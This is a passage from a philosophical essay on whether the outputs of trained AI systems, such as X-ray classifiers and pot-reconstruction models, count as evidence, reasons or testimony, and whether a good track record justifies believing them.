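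Hornischer and Leitgeb also test what they call correctness, which is whether inputs that produce similar activations have the same label. In the later layers of their digit network, such inputs mostly do. This test has the same limitation, because on the 200 films, activations driven entirely by the mark would group the films in the same way as activations driven by the shadow.

One could also calculate a reasons vector for a thermometer, with patients as the worlds and the height of the mercury, suitably scaled, as the activation. The vector would show that the reading supports "this patient has a fever". Warming the thermometer in a cup of tea would mislead people in a predictable way, so it would also pass a simple intervention test. Yet few people would conclude that a thermometer treats anything as a reason. The calculation shows how strongly the reading would support a proposition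 for someone who updated on it by this rule. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe having a reason as a propositional attitude, which is an attitude, such as belief, towards a proposition. The vector alone does not establish that a network has such an attitude, but an observer can use it to assign reasons to the network's parts, and the interventions give her grounds for thinking that the assignment follows real causes.

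### Patterns that people cannot see

The examples so far have used features that a doctor recognises. A trained system may also respond to patterns that no person can perceive. If a feature can be a good reason only when people recognise it as relevant, these patterns could never be good reasons.

The best-known evidence that these patterns carry real information comes from an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, published by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a trained system gets it wrong. Ilyas and colleagues altered small photographs in ten categories so that a network would assign each one to the next category in a fixed order. They then gave each photograph the label of that next category, so a picture that still looked like a cat to a person was labelled "deer". They trained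 a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network classified about 44 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10. A network that learned only from what a person could see in the training pictures would have called cats deer, so this one must have learned the right answers from patterns in the invisible alterations. Because it succeeded on ordinary photographs, those patterns must occur there too and correlate with the true categories. Ilyas and colleagues called them non-robust features, because they are predictive but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

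Later work narrowed this result. In a published discussion of the paper the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures, so a pattern can fool a system without being predictive. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested the invisible patterns with networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of a picture. The patterns were of little use to these networks, but features that people can see remained useful. Li and colleagues regard the invisible patterns as something like shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the data without being properly connected to it.

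A good reason can still be an unfamiliar one. A shadow on the lung counts in favour of pneumonia even if a radiologist overlooks it, and nobody could see such shadows before there were X-ray machines. If a faint texture in the film appears far more often in patients with pneumonia, it also counts in favour of that diagnosis, even if no radiologist will ever see it.

But a texture could be predictive for different reasons. It might come from early inflammation, or from the way a portable scanner compresses its images at a hospital that uses the scanner for patients too ill to walk. Either way, the texture is evidence of pneumonia at that hospital. Inflammation would probably look much the same elsewhere, but another hospital may use its portable scanner for everyone, and there the compression texture would not indicate pneumonia. The doctor can use what she knows about lungs to judge whether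 a visible shadow indicates pneumonia in her patient, but she has no comparable knowledge about the texture. Buckner has similarly asked whether Ilyas and colleagues' features are something science could reliably investigate or only by-products of how networks process images.

### What a user loses

Suppose Graff is right that the doctor should read "shadow, lower right lung" as naming a cause. If the list is accurate, she can still use it to assess the score. She can look for the shadow on the film, and she may remember that this patient has an old scar in the same place. Her knowledge of the scar is a defeater, information that removes or weakens the support a piece of evidence gives. Because of the scar, the shadow is poor evidence of pneumonia in this patient, and so is a score that rests on it.

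The doctor cannot assume that the system has made the same allowance, or would have made it if the information had been available. A colleague who says "because of the shadow" usually thinks that the shadow comes from inflamed tissue. The doctor can expect her to have considered the more obvious alternatives and to change her mind on hearing about the scar, and can ask her what else would have changed it. These expectations are sometimes wrong, but they are reasonable because the colleague treats the shadow as evidence on a question she is trying to get right. If the shadow is only a cause of the score, the doctor has to look for the alternatives herself. If the word "reason" led her to think that somebody had already looked, she would have the kind of false expectation that worries Graff.

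When an explanation names a feature that a clinician can recognise, she can often consider alternative explanations for it. If it names a texture she cannot see, she cannot say what would count as an alternative. The explanation then adds little to what she can learn from how often similar scores have been right, and for which patients.

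## What kind of evidence is an output?

If high scores have usually been right for patients like hers, the doctor has some reason to believe the next one. But the score is calculated from a film she can see for herself, and one might think a calculation can only bring out information people already had. Philosophers of science first argued about this when discussing computer simulations, which start from equations rather than training cases.

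### Can a calculation be evidence?

Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, starts from two conflicting intuitions. A weather forecast seems to give people good reason to change their beliefs about tomorrow's weather. Yet a simulation works out the consequences of modelling assumptions, so its results look like predictions, which people seek evidence for.

Parker tests the matter against two accounts of evidence. On the first, a fact e is evidence for a hypothesis h if it is a good indication of h, meaning that e is likely if h is true and unlikely if h is false. This does not depend on what anybody knows. An unusual set of symptoms can be evidence of a disease that nobody has discovered. On the second account, which is Bayesian, e is evidence for h for a particular person if learning e warrants an increase in the probability she gives to h. Bayes' theorem gives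 her new probability:

p(h | e) = p(e | h) · p(h) / p(e)

Here p(h | e) is the probability of h given e, and all the terms reflect the person's background knowledge. On the Bayesian account, evidence can be weaker, since any increase in the probability of h is enough, but the person has to know something that connects e with h.

The two accounts can differ about an output. Suppose a weak X-ray system returns "pneumonia" for 60 in 100 patients with the disease and 40 in 100 without it. A doctor who knows these figures and initially gives a patient a 0.20 probability of pneumonia should raise it to about 0.27 when the system returns "pneumonia". The output is Bayesian evidence for her, but a poor indication of pneumonia. Now suppose a better system returns "pneumonia" for 95 in 100 patients with the disease and 2 in 100 without it, but the doctor knows nothing about how it performs. Its output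 is a good indication of pneumonia, but it may not be Bayesian evidence for her.

A simulation result can be evidence on both accounts. Parker imagines Jane, a layperson, who learns from a website comparing forecasts that one system's next-day temperature forecasts for her area are seldom wrong by more than a few degrees. Today it predicts 22 °C for tomorrow. Because the system is reliable, this result is a good indication that tomorrow will be around 22 °C, and because Jane knows that it is reliable, the result should also raise her probability for that outcome. The system must be reliable for the use in question. A system may predict tomorrow's high at Heathrow very well and do much worse across all the major airports of Europe.

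### Evidence that other evidence exists

Drops of water on a window are first-order evidence of rain. When an expert pathologist tells a patient that the tumour in his liver is benign, the patient instead learns that there is medical evidence for this conclusion, though he may not know what it is. If the pathologist is reliable, the verdict is also evidence that the tumour is benign. Parker treats it as a proxy for evidence that the patient lacks or could not interpret.

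Parker thinks simulation results are usually higher-order evidence in the same way. Her example is Sam, a meteorologist who helps his city issue heat warnings. A forecasting system he did not build predicts 41 °C for two days from now. The first-order evidence is a set of recent weather observations, which other people collected and from which the simulation starts. Sam has not seen these observations, and he lacks some of the specialist knowledge that went into the model. From the forecast he learns that the observations contain evidence for a temperature of about 41 °C.

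A simulation's output can give someone what Parker calls genuinely new knowledge, which is a conclusion that nothing they knew before was enough to warrant. Someone who knows his height, his weight and the formula for body mass index gains no genuinely new knowledge by working out that his index is 23.3, although the number may be news to him. The same can be true of scientists. Parker describes an astrophysicist, Sarah, who simulates how an undiscovered planet would affect icy bodies beyond Neptune. She built the model herself from Newtonian equations that she already accepts, so she finds out only what her existing knowledge entails. An imaginary person who held all of the scientific community's knowledge in a coherent form would learn nothing genuinely new from any simulation, but real scientists are rarely in that situation because the relevant knowledge is spread over many specialists.

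#### The bathroom scale

In a footnote, Parker raises a problem that threatens the distinction between first-order and higher-order evidence. The dial on her bathroom scale points to 60 kg, which seems to be first-order evidence about her weight. But the reading is also evidence that a plate inside the scale has moved by a certain amount, and the plate's position is itself evidence about her weight. If that makes the reading higher-order evidence, then nearly every observation is higher-order evidence, and the term no longer distinguishes a forecast from a thermometer reading. The doctor's example has the same problem, since a shadow on the film is evidence that X-rays reached the detector in a certain pattern.

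Parker mentions two replies without choosing between them. One is to restrict what counts as higher-order evidence, but it is hard to find conditions that exclude the scale and keep the forecast. Barnett (2016), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, lists six published definitions of the term and shows that they conflict. Three of them cover only evidence about evidence that someone has, which would exclude the scale, because nobody has the position of the plate as evidence. But these three also cover only evidence about the quality of other evidence, not about its existence, so they would exclude Sam's forecast too, at least as Parker describes it.

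Parker's other reply is that some facts, especially those inferred or derived from other facts, are aptly described only as higher-order evidence. A pathologist infers a verdict from test results, whereas the plate of a mechanical scale just pushes a dial. This seems closer to the distinction needed, but a digital scale calculates a weight from a measured voltage, and it would be odd if replacing the dial with a chip changed the kind of evidence the scale provides.

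How we classify an output may matter less than whether the user also has the data it was calculated from. People who weigh themselves read the scale without also inspecting its plate. A doctor looks at the film and then at an output the system calculated from that same film, so she risks counting the film twice.

### When there are no accepted equations

Parker's argument relies on a link between the observations and the forecast. Recent weather is a good indication of the coming weather because certain physical regularities hold. The observations of recent weather are also Bayesian evidence for anyone who knows those regularities well enough, as the people who built the model do. So when Sam takes the forecast as a sign that supporting evidence exists, the observations are in fact such evidence for some experts.

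In a trained system, the film takes the place of the observations, but there may be no known regularity that leads from the film to the output. Suppose the system responds to a faint texture that early inflammation leaves in the image. The texture is a good indication of pneumonia, but it is not Bayesian evidence for any person, because nobody has noticed it or knows what it indicates. The output would then show that the film contains evidence that no one could use directly. Parker's definition appears to allow this, just as her first account allows for symptoms of an undiscovered disease. But the patient can take the test results to another pathologist and ask whether they support the verdict, and the doctor here could not do the same.

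Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, discuss an example from archaeology. Researchers have built IberianVoxel, which completes broken Iberian pots as three-dimensional models, and archaeologists who assessed its reconstructions rated them between good and very good. Khosrowi and Finn imagine a more capable successor, AlphaPot. Its developers hide or damage parts of the scans in a very large collection of scanned pots and train it to predict the complete pots. It does well on test pots whose full shape they know. An archaeologist then gives it a pot whose missing pieces nobody has found, and it returns a plausible complete shape, with details that would help her work out when and where the pot originated.

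The reconstruction of a broken pot might be only a hypothesis, which an archaeologist would need evidence to support. Or it might already be evidence, which she could use to support further claims, for instance that two communities traded with each other. According to Khosrowi and Finn, which of these it is depends on the context. They compare the reconstruction with things archaeologists already accept as evidence, such as a similar pot that survived intact in the same layer of the site, or an expert's judgement of what the broken pot looked like.

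They defend two theses, the second more tentatively. The modest one is that the reconstruction is at least higher-order evidence in Parker's sense. People gain new knowledge from it if they do not have the training data, or if they have it but do not know how it bears on this pot.

Khosrowi and Finn's bolder thesis is that AlphaPot may produce "synthetic evidence", which is new in a stronger sense. A simulation's equations tightly constrain its results. There are no accepted equations for what they call the "grammar" of Iberian pottery, so training has to find a function that fills the gaps successfully. They compare this to recognising a good way to represent the data, rather than deriving what follows from known premises. Parker's imaginary person with all the community's knowledge would gain nothing from a simulation but might gain something from AlphaPot, because the community does not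 know the rule it uses.

A sceptic can reply that the relevant information was already in the training data, so the system only extracts it and the reconstruction is only higher-order evidence. Khosrowi and Finn answer by distinguishing two views of what a pattern is. On an ontic view, a pattern consists of facts about the world and exists whether or not anyone recognises it. On an epistemic view, a pattern comes into existence when someone sorts things into types, describes them abstractly and works out how the descriptions fit together. If the epistemic view is right, a trained system may create patterns that were not in the scans, and its outputs may be new to anyone who could not have made the same inference.

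This answer depends on the epistemic view being right, and Khosrowi and Finn present it conditionally. It also does not show that a new pattern is new evidence. In the shadow-and-mark example, three systems fit the same 200 films but disagree about a patient with a shadow and no mark. The sceptic cannot say that all these outputs were already in the films, because the films do not determine which output a system gives. The outputs differ because of the starting values of the weights and the way a programmer recorded the mark, neither of which is evidence about a patient's lungs. So training can add something to the data without adding evidence.

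Khosrowi and Finn could reply that AlphaPot has done well on pots it was not trained on, which suggests that whatever its training added suits real pots. This is a good reply as long as the new pot resembles the test pots in the relevant ways. But then the reconstruction counts as evidence because of the tests, and the theory of patterns adds little support.

They limit their claim to the historical sciences and do not think a reconstruction would settle anything by itself. Archaeologists would still have to analyse and interpret it, as they do with other evidence.

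### Instrument, expert or neither

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the established grounds for relying on instruments and experts do not carry over to the outputs of deep networks. They might if an output were relevantly like an instrument's reading or an expert's verdict. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, and asks what justifies them. In Duede's view, accuracy on past cases is not enough by itself, though whether it is enough is a separate dispute.

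Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. This has to happen as long as the voltage is high enough. Users do not have to understand such a process. Alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anybody had the concept of pH, and Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction. But they did need good reason to think that some stable process connected their instruments to the world.

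Litmus was opaque to the people who used it, but it turns red in acid because of chemistry that doesn't change. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays can lack such a stable connection. A physical process links the patient's lungs to the film, but the step from the film to "pneumonia" depends on a function that training selected, which would give the same result on any computer or if calculated by hand. If that function relies on a mark left by the scanner, its results can become unreliable when the hospital changes how it uses its scanners, because no physical law ties the mark to pneumonia.

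Duede also counts methods such as simulation and statistical techniques as instruments. Each carries out a procedure, and its users may rely on it because they know which principles the procedure implements and when those principles apply. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but mathematicians can defend its method of approximating a solution. Engineers know the procedure a deep network carries out, which is to pass weighted sums from layer to layer, but they do not know which principles about lungs or pots, if any, that procedure implements.

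Duede argues that experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. These higher-order reasons are acceptable only because somebody has the first-order reason, the proof itself. Duede takes this condition from the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with a person who has the necessary evidence. Duede grants for the sake of argument that a network has reasons, though Graff denies this. Even so, nobody could evaluate them, so the chain would not end with such a person.

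Duede concludes that relying on deep networks requires a new kind of justification, and finds a promising start in research where scientists experiment on trained models much as they experiment on nature. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reaches a related conclusion about trust. According to a widely held view, scientists who depend on work they cannot check must be able to trust the people who did it, and it is appropriate to trust only agents who can be held accountable. No accountable agent understands everything that an essentially opaque system has learned.

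*Of opaque oracles* replies that dependence on AI in science raises no new problem of this sort, and offers the protein-structure system AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. On this view, reliability is enough if researchers have established it empirically. That would give Hardwig's chain an end of a kind, since the researchers who tested the system have evidence and can answer for it. But their evidence is about the system, while the pathologist at the end of the patient's chain has evidence about the patient's tumour.

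### Can a machine testify?

Much of what people know comes from testimony, roughly what other people tell them. Many philosophers reject the comparison between testimony and the output of a system that returns sentences. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three assumptions behind this rejection: that a testifier must intend to deliver the testimony, that others must be able to assess her as a rational and responsible source, and that they must be able to trust her rather than merely rely on her.

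In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot be responsible for what they do. They follow Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means undertaking to defend it with reasons and accept its consequences. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell. But the parrot is at most a measuring instrument, and it has not made a claim that she could adopt as a premise.

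Sparrow and Flenady likewise say that an AI output by itself gives no reason for belief, and that a person has to vouch for it. That person need not be able to explain the machine completely. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has seen the machine work reliably over time.

That conclusion seems too strong. If a parrot reliably squawks at red things, its squawk is a good indication that something red is present, and it is Bayesian evidence for a listener who knows the parrot, whether or not anyone vouches for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady allow the inference from a reliable correlation. They also observe that a chatbot can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so Sparrow and Flenady's case has to rest on responsibility, which bears more on who must answer for a belief than on how well the evidence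 supports it.

Freiman agrees that machines lack intentions and cannot be responsible, but wants a concept for what people learn from them. An output is "AI-testimony" if it states a proposition or lets the user infer one, if an AI generated it and no other human was directly involved in delivering it, and if receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a person. A recorded station announcement and a brother's text message that a phone reads aloud both fail the second condition. The third condition is a matter of degree. It may explain why people respond to chatbots as they do, but it is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. If the X-ray system gave its result in a warm voice instead of as a number, the output would be closer to AI-testimony, but its likelihood ratio would stay the same.

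Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new concepts of this kind help much with the questions people want to answer, such as when to defer to a system. Bell would keep the ordinary concept of testimony and, while accepting that AI systems are not literally testifiers, model them as if they were, much as scientists reason about one thing by analogy with another. A conclusion about human testifiers then carries over only if it depends on features that the system shares. For example, the doctor knows that a colleague's verdict deserves less weight if the colleague has never seen patients like hers, and this plausibly holds for the system's score as well. A colleague would also normally have mentioned a blurred film, but the system may not have done so.

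### What depends on the classification

The kind of evidence an output provides affects whether the doctor may count it alongside the film. Barnett distinguishes the support higher-order evidence gives by itself from the support it gives when a person also has the evidence it is about. Jane has only the forecast and the liver patient has only the verdict, so they are in the first situation. The doctor is in the second because she also has the film. If she could see everything relevant in the film, an output that depended on the film alone would add nothing. In practice she may have missed something, so the output can add a little or a lot, but it is not a separate finding like a blood test. The same is true for the archaeologist, who has both a reconstruction and the surviving part of the pot.

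The classification also affects which defeaters to look for. A Geiger counter's reading loses its support if the voltage was too low. An expert's verdict can similarly lose its support if she was exhausted, but also if one of her particular reasons was bad. If the shadow on the film turns out to be a fold in the patient's gown, an output that rests on the shadow provides little evidence, but one that rests on a texture elsewhere in the film is hardly affected. A doctor who does not know which feature the output rested on cannot tell how far to lower her confidence. She also has to watch for changed conditions, as with an instrument.

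Mistakes from treating an output as an ordinary finding can be hardest to notice when people draw further inferences from it. Whatever follows logically from "this patient has pneumonia" is at least as probable as the diagnosis, and a doctor who accepts the diagnosis may use it as a premise, whether a colleague or a machine supplied it. Inferences from what is usually true are less safe. Suppose that of 100 intact pots with a narrow body, 80 have a flared rim and 20 have a straight one. One workshop made 60 of the flared pots and none of the straight ones. An archaeologist who digs up a narrow pot with a flared rim can put the probability that it came from that workshop at 60 in 80, or 0.75.

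Now suppose that her narrow pot has lost its rim, and AlphaPot gives every such pot a flared one because that is the most likely shape. The probability that the pot came from the workshop is 0.60, the same as before she used the system. If she treats the reconstructed rim as though she had dug it up, she will arrive at 0.75. The reconstruction could be evidence of the pot's origin if AlphaPot also responded to some slight curve in the surviving wall that archaeologists overlook. To know how strong that evidence was, she would need to find out where other pots with similar reconstructions had come from.

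## Is a good track record enough to justify believing an output?

The archaeologist checks the system's track record when she finds out where other pots with similar reconstructions came from. A hospital does the same if it counts how often cases with a score of 0.9 turned out to be pneumonia. People can count a system's successes without knowing what it responds to, so if a good record is enough to justify belief, opacity matters much less than it seems to.

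### Reliabilism

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its best-known form in 1979. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, apply it to machine learning using Richard Feldman's example of two birdwatchers. A novice and an expert see the same bird, and both correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher, but the novice is guessing and the expert recognises the bird. Only the expert's belief is justified, although she couldn't describe how her brain made the match. Smart and colleagues argue that a highly accurate network trained on millions of bird pictures can justify a belief in the same way.

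On this theory, the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. People can know that a door is closed by seeing it, without having studied the visual system. But the theory also implies that a doctor who knows nothing about how well an X-ray system performs is justified in believing its output, simply because the system is in fact excellent. Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of a man who is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. The man comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. His belief still seems irrational, and the doctor is in much the same position. In practice, then, she needs evidence that the system is reliable.

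### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, tries to say what could show this, using computational reliabilism, a theory Durán and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations. It holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and that an algorithm is reliable if most of its outputs are true. The rival view is that people need transparency, meaning they have to see how the algorithm arrived at the output.

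Durán uses BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to contrast transparency with computational reliabilism. During the pandemic, researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Someone who wants transparency would point to a diagram of the relationships in the system's data, which shows that baricitinib blocks a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. A computational reliabilist would ask how people built and tested the system, and would count its search method's long history of success in its favour.

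Such facts are "reliability indicators". A biologist relies on a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, because she has the background to interpret what she sees, and because other biologists can dispute her observations. Durán looks for similar support for algorithms. Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, sorts the indicators into technical robustness, computer-based scientific practice and the social construction of reliability.

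Technical robustness covers how people collect the data, choose the form of the system, test it and deal with its errors. The developers of a system that predicts the course of a disease can check its predictions against the records of earlier patients with the same type of the disease. Past failures, such as those of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, are also informative. Software errors caused the machine to give patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent a catastrophe if the software failed.

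Computer-based scientific practice concerns how a system connects to what scientists already know. If a system labels people as healthy, for example, someone has to decide whether "healthy" means having normal biological measurements or also depends on the values of the patient's community. Physicians may be the best judges of this, even if they cannot read the code. The social construction of reliability happens when wider communities debate a system, test it and try to replicate its results. Testing and replication are good ways of finding errors, so the process involves more than agreeing that a system is reliable, as the name may suggest.

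None of these indicators requires anyone to trace how the system reached a particular output, which is why the theory is supposed to justify belief without anyone inspecting the system's inner workings. Durán grants that no single indicator guarantees reliability, and he leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

Other philosophers have argued that people can do without explanations. Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. He concluded that carefully testing a medical system's accuracy matters more than explaining its outputs. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people can often justify using a system without knowing how it works inside. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that she makes exceptions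 for scientific discovery and public trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends Sam Baron's similar claim that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have a sound inductive basis.

The comparison with drugs is limited. Patients differ, but a molecule of aspirin is the same in every hospital, while scanner marks vary from one hospital to another.

### Accuracy without science

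Durán does not think that accuracy on past cases is enough to justify believing an output. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 730 of which showed people who were wanted for crimes or had been convicted of them. The network learned to separate the two groups by facial features, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.954. This means that if one photograph is picked at random from each group, the network gives the higher "criminal" score to the right one about 95 per cent of the time. Durán instead takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of the photographs correctly.

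Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. It does not show that the difference has anything to do with crime, since people in one set might just have smiled more.

Durán concludes that a neural network's classification of someone's face does not justify believing that the person is a criminal, however accurate the network is. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network is not connected to any body of knowledge about these. Ptolemy's model of the heavens also made accurate predictions, although it was badly wrong about how the planets move.

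This verdict does not fit the theory well, because a network that really was right about most new people would be reliable by Durán's own definition. Perhaps the lack of any supporting science makes such accuracy very unlikely. In that case, the indicators are only evidence of reliability, and a long enough record on representative new people could outweigh them. Alternatively, the lack of supporting science might rule out justification even if the network went on being right. That seems closer to what Durán says about the case, but it means that justified belief requires more than reliability. Grote and colleagues similarly observe that the indicators do not follow from an overarching theory of knowledge, and describe them as an assemblage of best practices.

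Durán also treats reliability as a propensity, meaning how well an algorithm would perform across an appropriate range of cases. If this is right, a track record is evidence of reliability, not reliability itself, and we have to assess how good that evidence is.

### What a test can guarantee

Part of the answer comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematical theory of when success on known cases carries over to new ones. Suppose developers have finished a system and test it on n cases that they did not use to build it. If the test cases are a random sample from the same population as the future cases, a result called Hoeffding's inequality applies:

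probability that the test result is off by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

"Off" here means different from the system's true accuracy in that population. With 1,000 test cases and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 0.013. So before they run the test, and without knowing anything about how the system works, the developers can be almost 99 per cent sure that the result will be within five percentage points of the true accuracy.

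The guarantee depends on how developers use the test. If they try 100 versions of the system on the same 1,000 cases and keep the best one, the chance that at least one result is misleading may be up to 100 times as high. Since 100 times 0.013 is more than 1, the formula no longer guarantees anything. Grote and colleagues therefore stress that developers must never use the test data to choose a system. Success on the training cases is even weaker evidence, because a large network can fit pure noise closely and then fail on new data.

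The other condition is that future cases come from the same population, and Grote and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. As the COVID-19 virus mutated, many early symptoms stopped being useful for predicting the disease. Using a system can also change the cases, as when a financial model influences the market it is supposed to predict. Grote and colleagues also ask whether a model trained on much of the internet can even be tested on data it has not seen.

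### From a record to a new case

Forecasting avoids that last difficulty, because nobody knows the answers when the systems make their predictions. Suppose a team of forecasting bots and a team of professional forecasters answer the same questions about future events, and their average scores are almost equal.

This would be good evidence that the bots forecast such questions about as well as the professionals do, so someone who has only the bots' forecast on a similar new question should take it about as seriously as one from the professionals. But the tie is between averages, and each team may have been much better on some kinds of question. The difference between their average scores also doesn't show how often either team was right. If the bots give an event a probability of 0.7, a user would still want to know how often the events they rated at 0.7 actually happened.

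A diagnostic system's track record can have similar gaps. Suppose such a system and a group of generalist physicians work through the same simulated emergency cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system is right 80 per cent of the time, and the physicians much less often.

0.80 would be a sensible probability that the system's diagnosis was correct for a case picked at random from the same pool of emergency simulations. That figure is at best a starting point for a real patient, who may forget a symptom or have a kind of illness that the simulations did not include. Because the physicians are generalists, the result also does not show how the system compares with the specialist to whom a doctor might refer a very hard case.

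### Which past cases count?

An accuracy figure describes a group of cases, and every patient belongs to many groups. The problem of choosing among them is called the reference-class problem. Suppose a hospital tests its X-ray system on 1,000 patients, and somebody then sorts the results:

| Patients | Number | System was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Without old lung scars | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
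| With old lung scars | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| With old lung scars, filmed on the portable scanner | 10 | 9 | 90% |

A doctor who knows only the overall figure can reasonably start with a confidence of 0.95. If she then learns that her patient has old scars, and that the system was wrong about four in ten such patients, she should be much less confident. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would not have noticed this error rate.

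But she shouldn't always use the smallest group. If her patient also had his film taken on the portable scanner, the accuracy in the last row is 90 per cent. But that row covers only ten cases, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. If she narrows the group until it contains only this patient, there is no record at all. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but the patient may belong to two equally narrow classes with different figures, such as people with scars and people over 80. To choose between them, the doctor would want to know which differences between patients affect the system's performance, and she may have no way of finding out if the system is opaque.

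High accuracy may also reflect the population more than the system. As Vandenburgh (2023) points out in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, if only 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will usually be right. A model that always returned "healthy" would be 98 per cent accurate but miss every case.

Reliabilism faces a version of this problem. The doctor's belief comes from using the X-ray system, and more specifically from using it on a patient with scars, and these two processes have different success rates. Reliabilists have to say which rate determines whether her belief is justified. According to Grote and colleagues, Stefan Buijsman answers that the output has to be reliable only in a local range of similar circumstances, as long as the range is large enough to show that the connection between input and output is not an accident. Durán likewise accepts that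 some algorithms may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had been successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched, or nearly matched, the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Disagreeing with local clinicians isn't necessarily a mistake, but hospitals in those countries could not rely on the American record alone.

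### Right by luck

Even when a reliable process leads to a true belief, the believer may not know that the belief is true. Vandenburgh argues that this can happen with trained systems, using an example based on a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues. A hospital trains a system to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The X-rays of patients with the disease come from one public collection and those of patients without it from another. The system does extremely well in testing, but it has learned to use other differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. This is a shortcut, since the space has nothing to do with the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from the X-rays of COVID patients, performance got worse.

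Suppose the shortcut usually works in this hospital, so the system is reliable, and it correctly returns "COVID" for a particular patient. Vandenburgh compares the doctor to someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14. That person's belief is true, and reading clocks is normally a reliable way to tell the time, but he doesn't know what time it is. His bad luck comes from his surroundings, since most clocks work, whereas the doctor's system itself relies on luck.

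Vandenburgh therefore thinks a second example is closer. A bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses, and there is no other evidence about whose bus it was. It is 80 per cent likely that the bus belonged to Blue Bus, but the court does not know that it did, and most people think the court should not hold the company liable on this basis alone. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the company's market share would have been the same whichever bus caused the crash, whereas the system's output depends on the patient's film. The system that always returns "healthy" is much more like the Blue Bus case.

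Vandenburgh explains what is missing in these cases with the safety condition, which several philosophers have proposed as a condition on knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in every sufficiently similar situation in which the person forms the same belief. The man with the stopped clock would have had the same belief a minute later, when it was false. Another company's bus could easily have caused the crash. The system might have returned "COVID" for a healthy patient who stood a little lower in the frame.

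Similarity here means similarity between situations rather than between images. If the patient stands a few centimetres to the left, many pixels change, although the situation is almost the same. If a hacker alters a healthy patient's film to match a sick patient's exactly, the system receives the same image in two very different situations. Vandenburgh concludes that engineers cannot simply use their existing measures of distance between images.

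A system can produce safe beliefs even if irrelevant features affect its calculations. Vandenburgh imagines a model that reports whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates x + 0.3xy, where y is also 0 or 1 and is irrelevant, and returns 1 if the result is above 0.5. An explanation might list y as a factor, but y never changes the answer. Conversely, safety can disappear without any change in the system. Suppose a COVID detector mistakes SARS for COVID. If a hospital with many SARS patients starts using it, even its correct diagnoses there become unsafe, because a patient it labels "COVID" could easily have been one with SARS. A track record from that hospital would reveal this problem, but not necessarily the shoulder shortcut, because the patients who would expose the shortcut might never come there.

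Vandenburgh holds that people need knowledge before they can stop investigating a question and act on the answer, so they should not fully trust a system unless it puts them in a position to know that its outputs are correct. A reliabilist could reply that there is no need to worry about mistakes that never happen. The system will keep being right if the space above the shoulders continues to indicate COVID in every patient the hospital sees, but the hospital cannot tell from the system's record whether that pattern will continue.

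Doctors also often have to act before they know. If an output reasonably raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.2 to 0.8, the doctor may be right to start antibiotics while waiting for another test, but should not cancel that test. An output that fails the safety condition can still be good evidence in this way.

### Who can answer for an output?

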